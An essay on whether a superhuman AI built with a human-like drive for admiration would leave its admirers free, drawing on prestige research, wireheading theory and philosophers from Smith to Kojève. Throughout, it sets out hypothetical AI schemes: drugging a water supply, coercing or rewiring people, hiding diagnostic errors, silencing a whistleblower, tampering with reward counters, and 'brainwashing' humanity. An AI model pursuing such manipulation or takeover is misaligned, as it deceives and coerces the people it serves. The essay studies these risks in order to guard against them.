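# Whether a prestige-seeking superhuman agent would keep its human admirers free

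## What prestige is, and the question a superhuman prestige-seeker raises

Anthropologists and psychologists use "prestige" to mean rank that rests on deference people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Dominance is rank that rests on force or the threat of it. A camp's best hunter, whom younger men follow around and help with his canoe, has prestige, while a man they obey because he might hit them has dominance. Many social animals have dominance hierarchies, but there is almost no evidence of prestige outside our species, according to *By Reverence, Not Fear*, a paper on prestige, religion and cooperation.

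Some researchers expect that a future general AI might use the same kinds of learning and motivation algorithms as the human brain, and they call such a system brain-like AGI. Steven Byrnes, who studies this possibility, argues in *Social drives 2* that humans have a drive, Approval Reward, that makes it feel good when people we like or admire feel good about us. Suppose an engineer built a similar drive into a superhuman agent, one that outperforms all humans in most skills, including persuasion and technology. The agent would then have a prestige drive, meaning it would want to be liked and admired as an end in itself. Such an agent sounds safer than one that wants to be feared, since people give admiration voluntarily and usually withhold it from brutes. It is much less clear whether the agent would still be safer if it could also coerce, rewire or replace its admirers.

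### How prestige works

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain prestige as a trade in information. Humans live by techniques that no one could work out alone, so a great deal depends on whom a learner copies. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, break the theory into three evolutionary steps. First, as our ancestors became better at copying, selection favoured those who could rank possible teachers by signs of skill and success. Everyone then wanted to be near the same few teachers, and learners began to compete for access by paying for it with help, small gifts, public praise and deference in conversation. The third step follows because other people can see these payments. A newcomer who cannot judge how well someone shoots can still see whom the others watch and imitate, and can copy that person too. (This is also how prestige can come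 loose from competence.)

A skilled hunter has a few apprentices. He leaves camp early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots and puts a third feather on his arrows. An apprentice cannot tell which of these habits make him successful, so she copies most of them, and she carries his kills in return for being allowed to come along. Suppose a season with him is worth 10 to her, and a season with the next-best hunter, in a camp a day's walk away, is worth 8. The first hunter can ask for help and praise worth up to 2 more than his rival asks. If he asks for more than that, or mistreats her, she does better by leaving. He then loses her help, and he also loses an onlooker, since newcomers could see from her attention that he was worth copying.

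If the same hunter held his apprentices by threatening to beat them, they would still defer to him, but they would do it to avoid a beating, and they would keep their distance where they could. People approach those who have prestige and avoid those who dominate, and this difference is one of the main things researchers use to tell prestige from dominance.

### Are there really two routes to rank?

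*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known test of the theory. The researchers put 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, with a $5 bonus each for a good one. Afterwards the students rated one another on scales for dominance ("I'm afraid of him/her") and prestige ("I respect and admire him/her"). The researchers also measured each member's influence objectively, by how close the group's final ranking came to that member's private one.

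Dominance and prestige were unrelated (a correlation of .01), but each correlated with influence as the other members perceived it, at .68 for dominance and .57 for prestige. Both correlations fell to a weak .17 when influence was measured by behaviour, and dominance and prestige together accounted for only 12% of the variation in that measure. The clearest difference was that group members liked the prestigious (.73) and were indifferent to the dominant (−.06), whom outside observers mildly disliked. In a second study, 59 students wore eye trackers while they watched two minutes of video of three group members. They looked at a member about 1.6 seconds longer for each extra point of perceived dominance and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige, after the researchers allowed for who spoke most and who sat in the middle.

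So people can gain influence and attention by either route. The evidence is correlational and comes from North American undergraduates who had just met and had little to fear from one another.

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, doubt that the second route contributes much to status. They argue that researchers built the usual scales to make dominance and prestige look independent, and that a dominant person often benefits the group, for instance by defending it. They used ratings from 2,751 people in 14 nations of how 240 traits, acts and events, such as being physically strong or doing work for charity, affect a person's status. Separate American raters judged how far each item showed an ability or a willingness to benefit others, or to harm them. With all four judgements in one statistical model, both benefit judgements predicted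 status strongly (standardised effects of .28 to .60). The ability to harm added a little for men (.11) but nothing reliable for women, and the willingness to harm added nothing reliable for either.

Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Durkee and colleagues asked what raises someone "in the eyes of his peers", which is close to asking about esteem, whereas Cheng and colleagues mostly measured influence. A bully may well have influence without esteem. The dispute is still open, and *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a review of research on pride, continues to treat the two routes as distinct and largely independent. The esteem result is more relevant to an agent that wants admiration, and it is mildly encouraging, because hurting people seems to earn very little esteem. But Durkee and colleagues explain the result partly by the tendency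 of human groups to gang up on aggressive members, which would not work against an agent that no group could defeat.

Anyone who hopes to copy the human drive for prestige into a machine will find little neuroscience specific to it. Nearly all the evidence for the split is behavioural, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of the neuroscience, found almost no brain-imaging work that separates freely given deference from rank in general.

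### What keeps prestigious people decent

Among Kalahari foragers, a hunter who has made a couple of kills in a row takes time off to avoid envy, and his band insults his meat to curb his pride. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews customs like these along with other restraints on high-ranking people. Followers can leave, because marriage ties and gift exchange give them friends in other bands. They can withhold things that nobody can force out of them, such as wholehearted help on a hunt, which gives them what biologists call leverage. They can also act together against a stronger man, because weapons and language make him vulnerable to weaker people who plan together. Foragers punish bullies with anything from ridicule and ostracism to execution.

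Prestige can still do harm, because a leader can use followers to coerce other people. Henrich and colleagues describe the Melanesian "Big Man", a leader without formal office whose influence rests on his skills, oratory and generosity. His core followers are kin or people drawn by his knowledge, a second group follows him for the benefits he organises, and an outer group complies because he can threaten them.

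Henrich and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when prestige makes people cooperate and when it makes leaders generous. Each group has one leader, who acts first. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by *c* and produces a benefit *b* that the whole group shares equally. Each follower copies the leader with probability *p* and otherwise does what they learned as a child, and children learn mostly from adults who did well. The model has no punishment, reputation or repeated interactions. In large groups, cooperation spreads when *p*² × *b* is greater than *c*, because *p*² is the chance that any two followers both copied the leader and so behave alike. If followers copy half the time, *b* has to be more than four times *c*.

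This works only if the copying lasts. If followers go along out of deference or fear and then revert to old habits, cooperation cannot spread in large groups.

The result for leaders is more relevant here. A leader who cooperates gets back a share, *b*/*n*, from each follower who cooperates because of his example, which in a large group adds up to about *p* × *b*. If that exceeds his net cost, selection favours genes that make leaders more generous. But followers carry the same genes, and a follower who becomes generous by mistake bears the cost without influencing anyone. This hardly matters in groups of five, but in groups of 100 even a 20% chance of such a mistake sharply narrows the conditions under which the genes spread. So the model predicts extra generosity from prestigious leaders in small groups and none in large ones.

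In an experiment that Henrich and colleagues cite, the experimenters gave some players gold stars and applause after a trivia contest, though they chose these players at random. They then paired each starred player with an unstarred one in a game where both could cooperate or defect. Among players who moved first, starred players cooperated 55% of the time and unstarred players 33%. When starred players moved second, their rate fell to 13%. Their cooperation seems to have depended a good deal on being able to influence the other player's choice.

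The model leaves out rival leaders, and its followers cannot choose whom to follow. Henrich and colleagues suspect that rivalry would push leaders to contribute more.

### Which restraints fail for a superhuman agent

Comparable power is the first thing to disappear when the agent is superhuman, more or less by definition. Ridicule, ostracism and ambush work on a hunter because he sleeps, needs neighbours and can be killed by an arrow.

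The material gains also disappear if the agent can do for itself everything its followers could do for it. In the model, the leader is generous because he shares in what the group produces, so *b* is what human cooperation is worth to him. For such an agent, *b* is close to zero, and generosity brings no material return however faithfully people copy it. The model's small-group limit does not carry over directly, because it comes from followers sharing the leader's genes, and an engineer could build generosity into the agent alone. The model therefore does not forecast how a machine with billions of admirers would behave.

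The agent might simply prevent the apprentice from leaving, but even if she is free to go, she will put up with worse treatment from a better teacher. If a season with the agent is worth 1,000 to her and a season with the best human teacher is still worth 8, the agent can demand up to 992 more from her than the human does before she would gain by leaving.

Rivals are the one restraint that depends on the world rather than on the agent's abilities. Several agents of similar strength that all want human admirers might compete for them by treating them well, but they might also race to capture people before the others do.

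Admiration is what the agent still gets from people. People have leverage when they provide a benefit that nobody can compel, so the admirers have leverage only if the agent could not extract or manufacture the kind of admiration it wants. In that case they have quite a lot, even against something far stronger than they are.

### Four things that could happen to the admirers

The agent might keep its admirers free. They would still judge it by its real qualities, and they could ignore it, criticise it or leave without penalty. Admiration given under these conditions is earned admiration. Any other admiration is induced admiration, which an agent gets by manipulating or coercing people instead of impressing them.

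The agent might use threats to force people to praise it. This would leave human nature unchanged but interfere with the conditions under which people judge. Bribery and deception would do the same, more gently.

A superhuman prestige-seeker might breed people over generations to admire easily, or alter them faster with drugs, gene editing or changes to the brain. Their praise might still be sincere.

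Or the agent might replace its human admirers with ones it has built, either artificial minds or engineered organisms. It would then no longer need humans for admiration, and their fate would depend on whether it had any other reason to keep them.

The hunter had only the first two options, which is a large part of why the human record is uncertain evidence about the other two. An agent could also combine the options. For example, it could leave a few million people free because it valued their good opinion more, and build the rest of its audience.

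## Stating exactly what the agent wants

Suppose the agent could put a drug in the water supply that would make every human adore it. The drug is certain to work and costs almost nothing, and nobody could stop or punish the agent, so its choice depends only on what it wants. Two agents could both want to be admired, yet one would use the drug and the other would find the idea disgusting, because "wanting to be admired" covers at least four different wants.

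Maria, one of the agent's admirers, is a doctor who works with it every day. She thinks it is brilliant at diagnosis but otherwise rather boring, and would rate her admiration for it 6 out of 10. Once the drug had worked, she would sincerely say 10. If someone explained the plan to her today, she would rate it 0.

### Signs, feelings and present approval

The simplest agent wants signs of admiration, such as applause, kind words and high ratings, because its reward function (the part of a learning system that scores what happens) counts them. The drug would raise the count, but the agent could also write the ratings itself, play recorded applause into its own microphones or change the number in the counter. So it has little use for the drug or for Maria, though it has a reason to stop her from resetting the counter.

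An agent is wireheading when it raises its own measure of success directly instead of achieving what its designers wanted to measure. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). The easy problem is that standard reinforcement learners act to maximise the reward they predict, so they have an incentive to hack the system that supplies it.

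The remedy is to have the agent judge each plan by the scoring rule it has while it is planning. Suppose the rule awards a point for every person who admires the agent. An agent that chooses plans by predicting what its points counter will read will tamper with the counter. If it instead applies its present rule to the future it predicts, it will leave the counter alone, because a future with a tampered counter and no admirers scores nothing. Demski calls this second kind of agent an observation-utility agent. The rule also has to be about people, not what the agent's sensors pick up. Demski imagines a system that has learned from examples to recognise bridge-building, which could satisfy itself by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera.

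With both repairs made, the agent wants feelings of admiration in actual people. Recorded applause is worthless to it, and it needs Maria, or at least her brain. But it also has a strong reason to drug her, because it counts the admiration that will exist after it acts, and the drug will raise hers from 6 to 10. Her horror at the plan today is at most an obstacle. The hard problem is that when a measure of success depends on how much a human likes something, an agent can usually raise it by changing the human. The remedy for the easy problem doesn't help, because no one has tampered with the rule. Once drugged, Maria really does adore the agent, and the agent's present rule gives that the highest score.

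Making the agent less patient would not solve the problem, because it would still want a feeling that its own actions will produce. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI that single-mindedly wants people to be pleased with its answer in the short term will at best try to please and convince them, whether or not the answer is correct. If it wants them to be pleased in the long term, he expects it to try to take over the world and brainwash them.

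An engineer could add a rule that the admiration of drugged people doesn't count. The agent could then deceive people, or breed a population that admires easily. The engineer would have to think of every such method in advance, and the agent is cleverer than the engineer. Demski describes the same problem with penalising a system for each way it might fool itself, where designers add patch after patch until a change of perspective makes the patches unnecessary.

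One way to approach the hard problem is to have the agent seek the approval of people as they are now. If *A*(*h*, *x*) is how highly people in condition *h* rate *x*, then an agent that wants future admiration picks the plan *p* with the highest *A*(people after *p*, the agent). If *p* is the drug, Maria rates the agent 10 afterwards. An agent that wants present approval picks the plan with the highest *A*(people now, *p*). Maria now rates the drug plan 0, so the agent drops it. Approval-directed agents, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, are an attempt to build something like this. Such an agent would consider far more plans than Maria could read, so in practice it would have to use a learned model of her, and an error in that model could let a bad plan through.

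The word "now" is also ambiguous. If the date it refers to moves forward with time, the agent can begin with something Maria likes, such as a warmer manner, and next year a Maria who has had a year of that warmth will judge its next step. She might approve of every step and still end up somewhere she would originally have refused to go. If "now" means a fixed date, the agent must always answer to people as they were on that date, including their mistakes. Byrnes describes a similar choice about whether to lock in an AI's values. Both options feel unacceptable to him, but he leans towards not locking them in, which is how human societies already live.

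Present approval also protects only people who object. If some of Maria's colleagues fully understood the plan and liked it, an agent with this want would have no reason to refuse them the drug.

### Pride, and where it might come from

An agent could also want to be what the people it admires would approve of, whether or not they ever find out. In humans this is one kind of pride. Byrnes illustrates it in *Act-based approval-directed agents* (2026) with a man called Alex, who greatly admires Hugh and believes that Hugh cares about honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's good opinion, and he is confident that he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But Alex has to think about the trick before he can carry it out, and as he does, he imagines Hugh's reaction. The imagined Hugh knows about the trick and is appalled, so the plan immediately feels bad to Alex. He may still cheat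 if other motives outweigh the feeling.

If the agent felt about Maria as Alex feels about Hugh, it would leave the water supply alone, but for a different reason than an agent that wants present approval. An agent that wants present approval needs an accurate estimate of what real people think, whereas Alex needs only his idea of Hugh. That idea could be quite wrong, and Hugh could be dead or a cartoon character.

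Byrnes traces this kind of pride to Approval Reward. He treats the brain as a learning system whose reward function counts pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, so that people come to want whatever tends to bring about the good things. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes Approval Reward as strongest when two people are together and paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased while dealing with you, you feel good, and if she seems displeased, you feel bad. *Social drives 1* (2025) lists it as one of four streams of reward that Byrnes attributes to a single brain circuit. Another, Sympathy Reward, makes a friend's happiness pleasant whatever the friend is thinking about. The other two make it pleasant to see enemies suffer or to provoke them.

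The reward depends on Zoe registering as both a friend and someone important, which is why a few words from a hero can stay with a person for life, while a stranger's compliment is soon forgotten. Someone who knows what it is like to please Zoe also gets a fainter version of the same feeling from imagining her pleased. Imagining this is easy, and Byrnes guesses that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day in most people, often when they are alone.

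A young hunter who has this drive will want the best hunter in camp to like her, because someone who likes you is pleased whenever you turn up. This is prestige-seeking. She will also cut up meat the way he considers proper, which is norm-following. When she is alone in the bush, she may still cut it his way and feel a little pride at the thought of how it would look to him. Byrnes thinks she would pay much less attention to the norms of people who don't impress her, as thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore their parents' generation. In a comment on *6 reasons*, he says the wish to dominate comes mainly from a different drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths whose Approval Reward is very weak. If he is right, an engineer could in principle make an agent like being admired without also making it like being feared.

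Ordinary reward training would probably not give a machine pride. Suppose a programmer secretly watches a robot and presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. Byrnes argues that the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rules, with an underlying tendency to deceive. The button depends on what the programmer can see, so the robot loses no reward by breaking a rule in secret. Approval Reward also depends on what the person is thinking. Someone who considers stealing from Zoe imagines her reaction and feels bad before doing anything.

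All of this is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes based it largely on general principles of neuroscience and everyday behaviour, and the small groups of hypothalamic cells he puts at the centre of the circuit are hypothetical. There is independent evidence that approval works as a reward. Hughes (2018) cites earlier findings of a "common currency" between social approval and rewards such as money, but also stresses that the social setting can change the experience considerably. Those findings do not show which circuit is responsible, or whether imagined approval uses it too.

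The evidence on pride is more specific but still ambiguous. Sznycer and colleagues (2017) tested in 16 nations whether the pride people expect to feel matches how highly others would rate them. The study had 2,085 participants, according to UC Santa Barbara. One group rated how positively they would view another person who was, for example, skilled, trustworthy or generous. A different group rated how proud they would be if the same things were true of themselves. The two groups' answers matched closely in every country. Approval Reward would lead one to expect this match, but so would the view that pride is simply a good forecast of praise. That view is closer to the researchers' own explanation. They think pride evolved to steer people towards acts that win them others' respect. The two explanations predict different results when someone could win the praise without deserving it, but the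 participants were imagining that they really had the qualities.

Byrnes does not expect machines to develop the drive by themselves. He writes in *6 reasons* that if general AI comes from reinforcement learning, it will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. In the comments on that essay, he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in such a system, though he has no proof either way.

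### Adoring fans

Approval Reward does not single out one of the four wants. It gives people both a desire for others' future good opinion and pride in living up to their idols, and it is unclear which would govern a superhuman agent. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes presents the dispute as an imagined conversation between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides.

The pessimist thinks people want prestige and generally act to have more of it in the future. In the pessimist's view, this motive doesn't explain everything people do, but it is real and sometimes very strong. A superintelligence with the same motive, the pessimist argues, would "brainwash humans into adoring fans" and then alter their brains to make them capable of far more adulation than any human can feel today. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can produce some cooperation among people of similar power,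 who can catch and shame one another, but cannot make a superintelligence nice to humans.

The optimist agrees that Approval Reward produces desires of this kind, but says it also produces pride, which isn't a plan to get anything from anyone. People try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them, since it doesn't exist. The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, and the optimist replies that this is very uncommon. Byrnes makes the same argument himself in the comments on *Act-based approval-directed agents*, where he says that this pride grows out of a lifetime of approval and is "definitely NOT the same" as planning to maximise future approval.

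The pessimist describes an agent that wants future admiration, and the optimist points out that human admiration-seekers also want something else. These claims are compatible, but the pessimist and the optimist disagree about whether the pride would last in an agent with nothing to fear.

The pessimist cites Byrnes himself as evidence that the agent wouldn't keep its admirers free. Byrnes is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he feels tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because he could get caught. A superintelligence could think of lies for which getting caught was inconceivable, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is sure that he is right. The optimist concludes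 that Byrnes is protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct, which doesn't require anyone else to have power over him.

Perhaps so, the pessimist answers, but over the years pride needs contact with real approval and real disgrace. People lose their judgment when they live in isolation or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and the optimist admits that Lee's power was not absolute. For example, he couldn't alter Singaporeans' brains.

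Byrnes thinks some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. He doubts that rewarding a machine with the approval of one person, Hugh, would be enough. Hugh might sometimes approve of the machine when it wasn't being honest, but he would be expressing approval every time. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts at once to the impression the machine makes. Byrnes expects this to produce a conventional status drive, in an agent happy to lie, cheat and steal for approval.

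Even a machine that acquired pride would probably also want future admiration, as people do. That mixture is dangerous because, as the pessimist remarked, the agent might enlarge people's capacity for adulation. Suppose an agent gives 99% of its weight to pride and 1% to future admiration. If it drugged Maria, it would lose 20 points of pride, or 19.8 after weighting. The drug would raise her admiration by only 4 points, worth 0.04, so the agent leaves her alone. But if it can rebuild her brain until she feels admiration at a level of 10,000, the gain is 9,994 points, worth about 99.9, and it goes ahead. The calculation assumes that the agent adds its motives together and never has enough admiration. Maria would be safe if the agent stopped valuing extra admiration at any gain below 1,980 points per person, or if pride worked as a veto.

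Byrnes's two voices have a similar argument about an agent that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect social norms. The pessimist fears that it would get around the norms by shifting them gradually until everyone is on a drip of bliss. It might do this without intending to, much as human culture has drifted without anyone steering it. The optimist thinks that a single superhuman agent would have the foresight to notice this pattern, and that its pride would make it object. Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle, but that someone would have to get the balance of motives right. An agent that wanted admiration could drift in the same way, through many small changes in how people are brought up to regard it.

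Pride also keeps the agent only from doing what it believes its idols would mind. An agent that admired conquerors might be proud of the drug. One commenter on the essay about Alex and Hugh asks what would correct an imagined judge whose opinions had drifted away from what is actually good, and Byrnes replies that he is not offering a plan for building such a system. He had noticed this danger in humans in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay that he now regards as largely out of date, where he wrote that people can turn their lives upside down to impress idols who would not actually be impressed.

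On Byrnes's account, disapproval also stops hurting if you don't think about the person who disapproves, or if you come to see them as an enemy or as unimportant. Someone whose friends dislike his interests may find other friends. An agent that outgrew human company could do the same, and Maria's contempt would no longer trouble it. It would then have no motive to drug her, but its pride would no longer give it a motive to treat her well.

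### Smith on praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist, made much the same distinction between wanting admiration and wanting to deserve it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he writes that people desire both praise and praiseworthiness, which means being something that would deserve praise even if nobody gave it. Someone who applauds us for a thing we did not do "applauds not us, but another person", and Smith thinks that only a vain or foolish person could enjoy it. He compares the seeker of unfair praise to a man who bribes every judge in his lawsuit. The man wins a unanimous verdict but learns nothing about whether he was in the right, and he would never have paid the bribes if he had gone to court only to find that out.

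An agent that drugs the water supply to win admiration is like Smith's man who bribes all the judges in his lawsuit. If the agent wanted admiration only as proof of its merit, the drug would defeat its purpose. But Smith adds that the man also wanted to win his lawsuit. Praise has some value for its own sake, he admits, so even people "very much above the common level" have sometimes sought it by very unfair means. He believes that in a well-formed mind the desire to be praiseworthy is stronger than the desire for praise. This is a moralist's judgement of character, not a measurement. He also says that people differ a good deal, and that some care much more about praise.

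Scholars disagree about where the love of praiseworthiness comes from. Smith wrote that it is "by no means derived altogether" from the love of praise, and Ryan Patrick Hanley thinks it comes first. *Love Redirected* (Sivertsen 2017) argues that people first want praise from those around them, and later redirect that desire towards an "impartial spectator", an imagined and well-informed judge of their own conduct. Sivertsen points out that most of Smith's discussion of the love of praiseworthiness appeared only in the sixth and last edition of the book, and that this discussion hardly explains how anyone acquires it. His account is very close to Byrnes's, in which pride begins with the approval of real people and continues with the approval of imagined ones. If both are right, an engineer who copied the human route would first have to make a machine that wants praise, and hope that the desire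 was redirected before the machine could bribe the judges.

Smith also noticed that people need praise less when they are sure of their own merit. Poets can never be certain that a poem is good, so criticism torments them, and they form cabals to win over the public and turn it against their rivals. Mathematicians can prove their results and are often indifferent to how the public receives them. Smith had heard that Newton's *Principia* was neglected for several years, and he doubted that this had disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour.

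Like the mathematician, a superhuman agent could judge most of its work without anyone else's opinion. For example, it could check its diagnoses against what happened to the patients. Maria's honest opinion would add very little, except on questions the agent could not settle alone, such as whether it is boring. If it valued praise only as evidence, it would not be tempted to drug her, but it would also have hardly any reason to want her as a judge. If it also valued approval for its own sake, it would still need hers, but the same desire leads Smith's litigant to bribe the court.

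## Checking whether forced or engineered admiration would still be prestige

Smith's litigant spoils his verdict by paying for it, though he may still enjoy winning. Other philosophers go further and argue that anyone who forces people to honour him gets no honour at all. If that is right, a superhuman agent that wants prestige already has a reason to keep its admirers free, without engineers having to add one.

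Praise won by threats doesn't seem to fit the definition of prestige. If the agent frightens Maria into praising it, it gains only dominance over her. But an agent that enjoyed her praise could reply that it never cared whether the praise counted as prestige. The philosophers try to explain why such an agent should still feel cheated by forced praise.

### Honour, mastery and love

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle rejects the idea that honour is what makes a life good. He considers it too superficial because it depends on the people who give it, whereas a real good should belong to its owner and be hard to take away. He adds that people who pursue honour want it from people of practical wisdom who know them, and want it for their virtue. They seem to be looking for reassurance that they are good, so Aristotle concludes that even they rate virtue above honour.

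Aristotle doesn't discuss forced honour there, but it follows that a man who wants reassurance will get none from someone who honours him under threat, just as he gets none from a fool or a stranger. Yet elsewhere in the book Aristotle observes that people with power and wealth want to use them to get honour, and a tyrant has the same wish and more power than most.

G. W. F. Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) contains the most famous version of the argument. Hegel holds that a self-conscious being needs another self-conscious being to acknowledge it. When two of them meet, each is sure of its own importance but has no confirmation of it. They fight to the death, each risking its life to show that it values something more than staying alive. If one kills the other, the survivor gets no acknowledgement, so the fight has to end with one of them giving in to save its life and becoming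 the other's bondsman. The master is now acknowledged, but the acknowledgement goes only one way, and it comes from someone he has made dependent on him, when he wanted it from an independent mind. The bondsman does better in the long run, because in shaping things by his labour he discovers that he has a mind of his own.

Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in the 1930s, centred his reading of the master and slave on the master's disappointment. In *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, he argues that animals desire things, whereas human beings also desire one another's desire. A soldier wants the enemy's flag, which is useless to him, because other people want it. Wanting recognition means wanting to be what other people value. Kojève says the two men fight for "pure prestige", although an anthropologist would say that the winner gets dominance. The winner has risked his life for "a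 recognition without value for him", because he regards the slave as a thing or an animal. According to Kojève, the master could be satisfied only by recognition from someone he considers worthy of giving it, and he no longer sees the man he enslaved that way.

It is doubtful whether Hegel meant all of this. Arthur (1983) describes Kojève's reading as quasi-Marxist. According to a blog post from Cambridge University Press, some recent scholars think the chapter isn't about social life at all, and a few take master and slave to be two parts of one mind. The argument may be good even if it isn't Hegel's, but it is not an observation of how slaveholders felt.

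Jean-Paul Sartre made a similar point about love in 1943. Holmes and Daniel, in *The Lover-Beloved Relation Reconsidered*, quote him as saying that the lover wants "to possess a freedom as freedom", not to own the beloved as one owns a thing, so an automaton's devotion would not satisfy him. Sartre also considered a case much like the drug in the water supply. If Tristan and Isolde fall madly in love because of a potion, he wrote, "they are less interesting". HuffPost's *Sartre on Love, Sexual Desire and Relationships* explains this remark by saying that the potion cuts out their consciousness.

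Sartre's lover is a worrying model for an agent, though, because he wants the beloved to choose him freely and also to be unable to stop. Sartre thinks this is impossible and that love therefore fails. *Sartre and the Possibility of Authentic Love* (Gibson, 2019) explains the lover's motive as a wish for a fixed nature, which he hopes to get by capturing the other person's freedom. An agent with that wish would have no use for a drugged Maria, but it would have a strong motive to steer what she chose next year while letting her feel that she was choosing.

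### Why nobody can sell admiration

In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit reach a related conclusion, starting from the fact that esteem is an evaluation and people don't choose how their evaluations come out. Maria can decide whether to look at the agent's work, but not whether it strikes her as good. So if she offered to think better of the agent for $100, the agent would know that it was buying only kind words. Threats have the same problem. At gunpoint, Maria can say that her admiration is a 10, but she can't make herself feel more than the 6 she already feels.

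Esteem is hard to buy on a larger scale too. Anderson (2024), in *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, notes that rich people who want the esteem that goes with good taste can pay for accent coaches and stylists, but still have to master the lessons themselves.

Brennan and Pettit think a market in esteem is still possible, however, because people can trade services that lead to esteem. One is attention: a critic can agree to read the books a writer is proud of and ignore the embarrassing early ones. Another is testimony, as when someone praises the writer to third parties. The last is association, as when a Nobel laureate takes on a collaborator, who then shares some of the laureate's glory. These services work as long as the bargain stays hidden. If onlookers know about it, they stop believing that the praise is sincere.

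Brennan and Pettit also discuss the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress. They think it applies to virtues much more than to skills. A pianist who is plainly showing off still plays well, but someone who is plainly being kind for an audience gives little evidence of kindness. A prestige-seeking agent could therefore be open about wanting admiration for its diagnoses. If it wanted people to think it kind, it would have a reason to hide the motive, and they mention concealment and manufactured evidence as ways to do so.

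The agent could engineer Maria's admiration without threatening or drugging her. Suppose it makes 1,000 diagnoses, gets 50 wrong, and passes 40 of the mistakes to a hospital where she knows nobody. She sees 960 cases with 10 mistakes, an error rate of about 1% when the real one is 5%, and her admiration rises from 6 to 8. Her admiration is sincere, and nobody has paid her for it. Brennan and Pettit say that esteem is also partly comparative, since people notice honesty more where most people are dishonest. So the agent could rise in her opinion just by letting the human doctors around her get worse.

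These tricks work because esteem is involuntary. In the simplest case described in Brennan and Pettit's *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), one person does something, another sees it, and a favourable or unfavourable attitude follows at once. Maria can't sell her esteem because she doesn't control it, but someone who controls what she sees, or who can change how she reacts to it, could still produce it. Brennan and Pettit call esteem "an untradable commodity", but a superhuman agent need not trade for it.

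### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers supply an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The agent wants people's admiration because of what it would confirm, namely that the agent deserves it.
2. Admiration confirms this only if people would have been less likely to admire a worse agent.
3. People who praise the agent under threat, or because it has drugged them, would have praised a worse agent just as much.
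4. So admiration obtained in these ways doesn't give the agent what it wants.
5. So an agent that understands this will keep its admirers free.

Simple arithmetic supports the middle of the argument. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that it is wise, and a free judge would admire a wise agent nine times out of ten and an unwise one three times out of ten. Admiration from one such judge then multiplies the odds by three, and admiration from five who judge independently multiplies them by 243. A threatened judge praises the agent whether or not it is wise, so the odds stay even however many threatened judges praise it.

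The opening premise holds for only some agents. "Wanting to be admired" can mean four things, and in two of them the agent doesn't care about confirmation, because it only counts applause or only wants people to feel admiration. Smith thought that humans want praise partly for its own sake, so even a very humanlike agent would only partly satisfy the premise.

The last step has a bigger gap. If forced admiration doesn't give the agent what it wants, the agent has no reason to force people *to admire it*, but it may have plenty of other reasons to force people. Hegel's master enslaved the bondsman and still enjoys the things the bondsman has worked on. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* calls this the pleasure of not having to work, and adds that Kojève didn't count it as true satisfaction. The master's dissatisfaction doesn't free the bondsman or teach the master anything.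 Kojève thinks that a master can be killed but not educated, because he has staked his life on mastery and can't see past it. In Kojève's account, the bondsman eventually changes things.

Unlike the master, a superhuman agent might foresee the disappointment, but it could still use force on people whose admiration it wasn't after. Suppose one of Maria's colleagues finds the 40 misfiled mistakes. If the agent frightens him into keeping quiet, Maria's admiration stays at 8, though the agent has used no force on her. Her admiration is not worth much as a judgment of the agent, because she hasn't heard the evidence against it. An agent that wanted only confirmation would therefore let the colleague talk, but one that also liked being at 8 might not.

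Anderson takes a political version of this worry from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. On Rousseau's account, people who win superior esteem go on to build institutions that fix their rank, keep it within their own group and hand it to their descendants. The esteem may have been real at first. Anderson thinks societies can prevent this, for instance by honouring individual achievement while insisting on equal political power. That remedy is not available against an agent that no combination of people can overrule.

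Kojève's requirement that the judge be worthy could also rule out humans. If the agent thought of people roughly as the master thinks of the slave, their praise would be worthless to it whether or not they gave it freely. A desire for admiration would then give it no reason to force people to admire it or to treat them well.

### Admirers who feel no pressure

A threat interferes with what Maria says but not with her opinion, whereas engineering changes the opinion itself. She can be free from one without being free from the other. After the drug, nobody is threatening her, and she could stop praising the agent without penalty if she wanted to. The loser in Hegel's and Kojève's fight gives in because he is afraid to die, but nobody has tampered with his mind.

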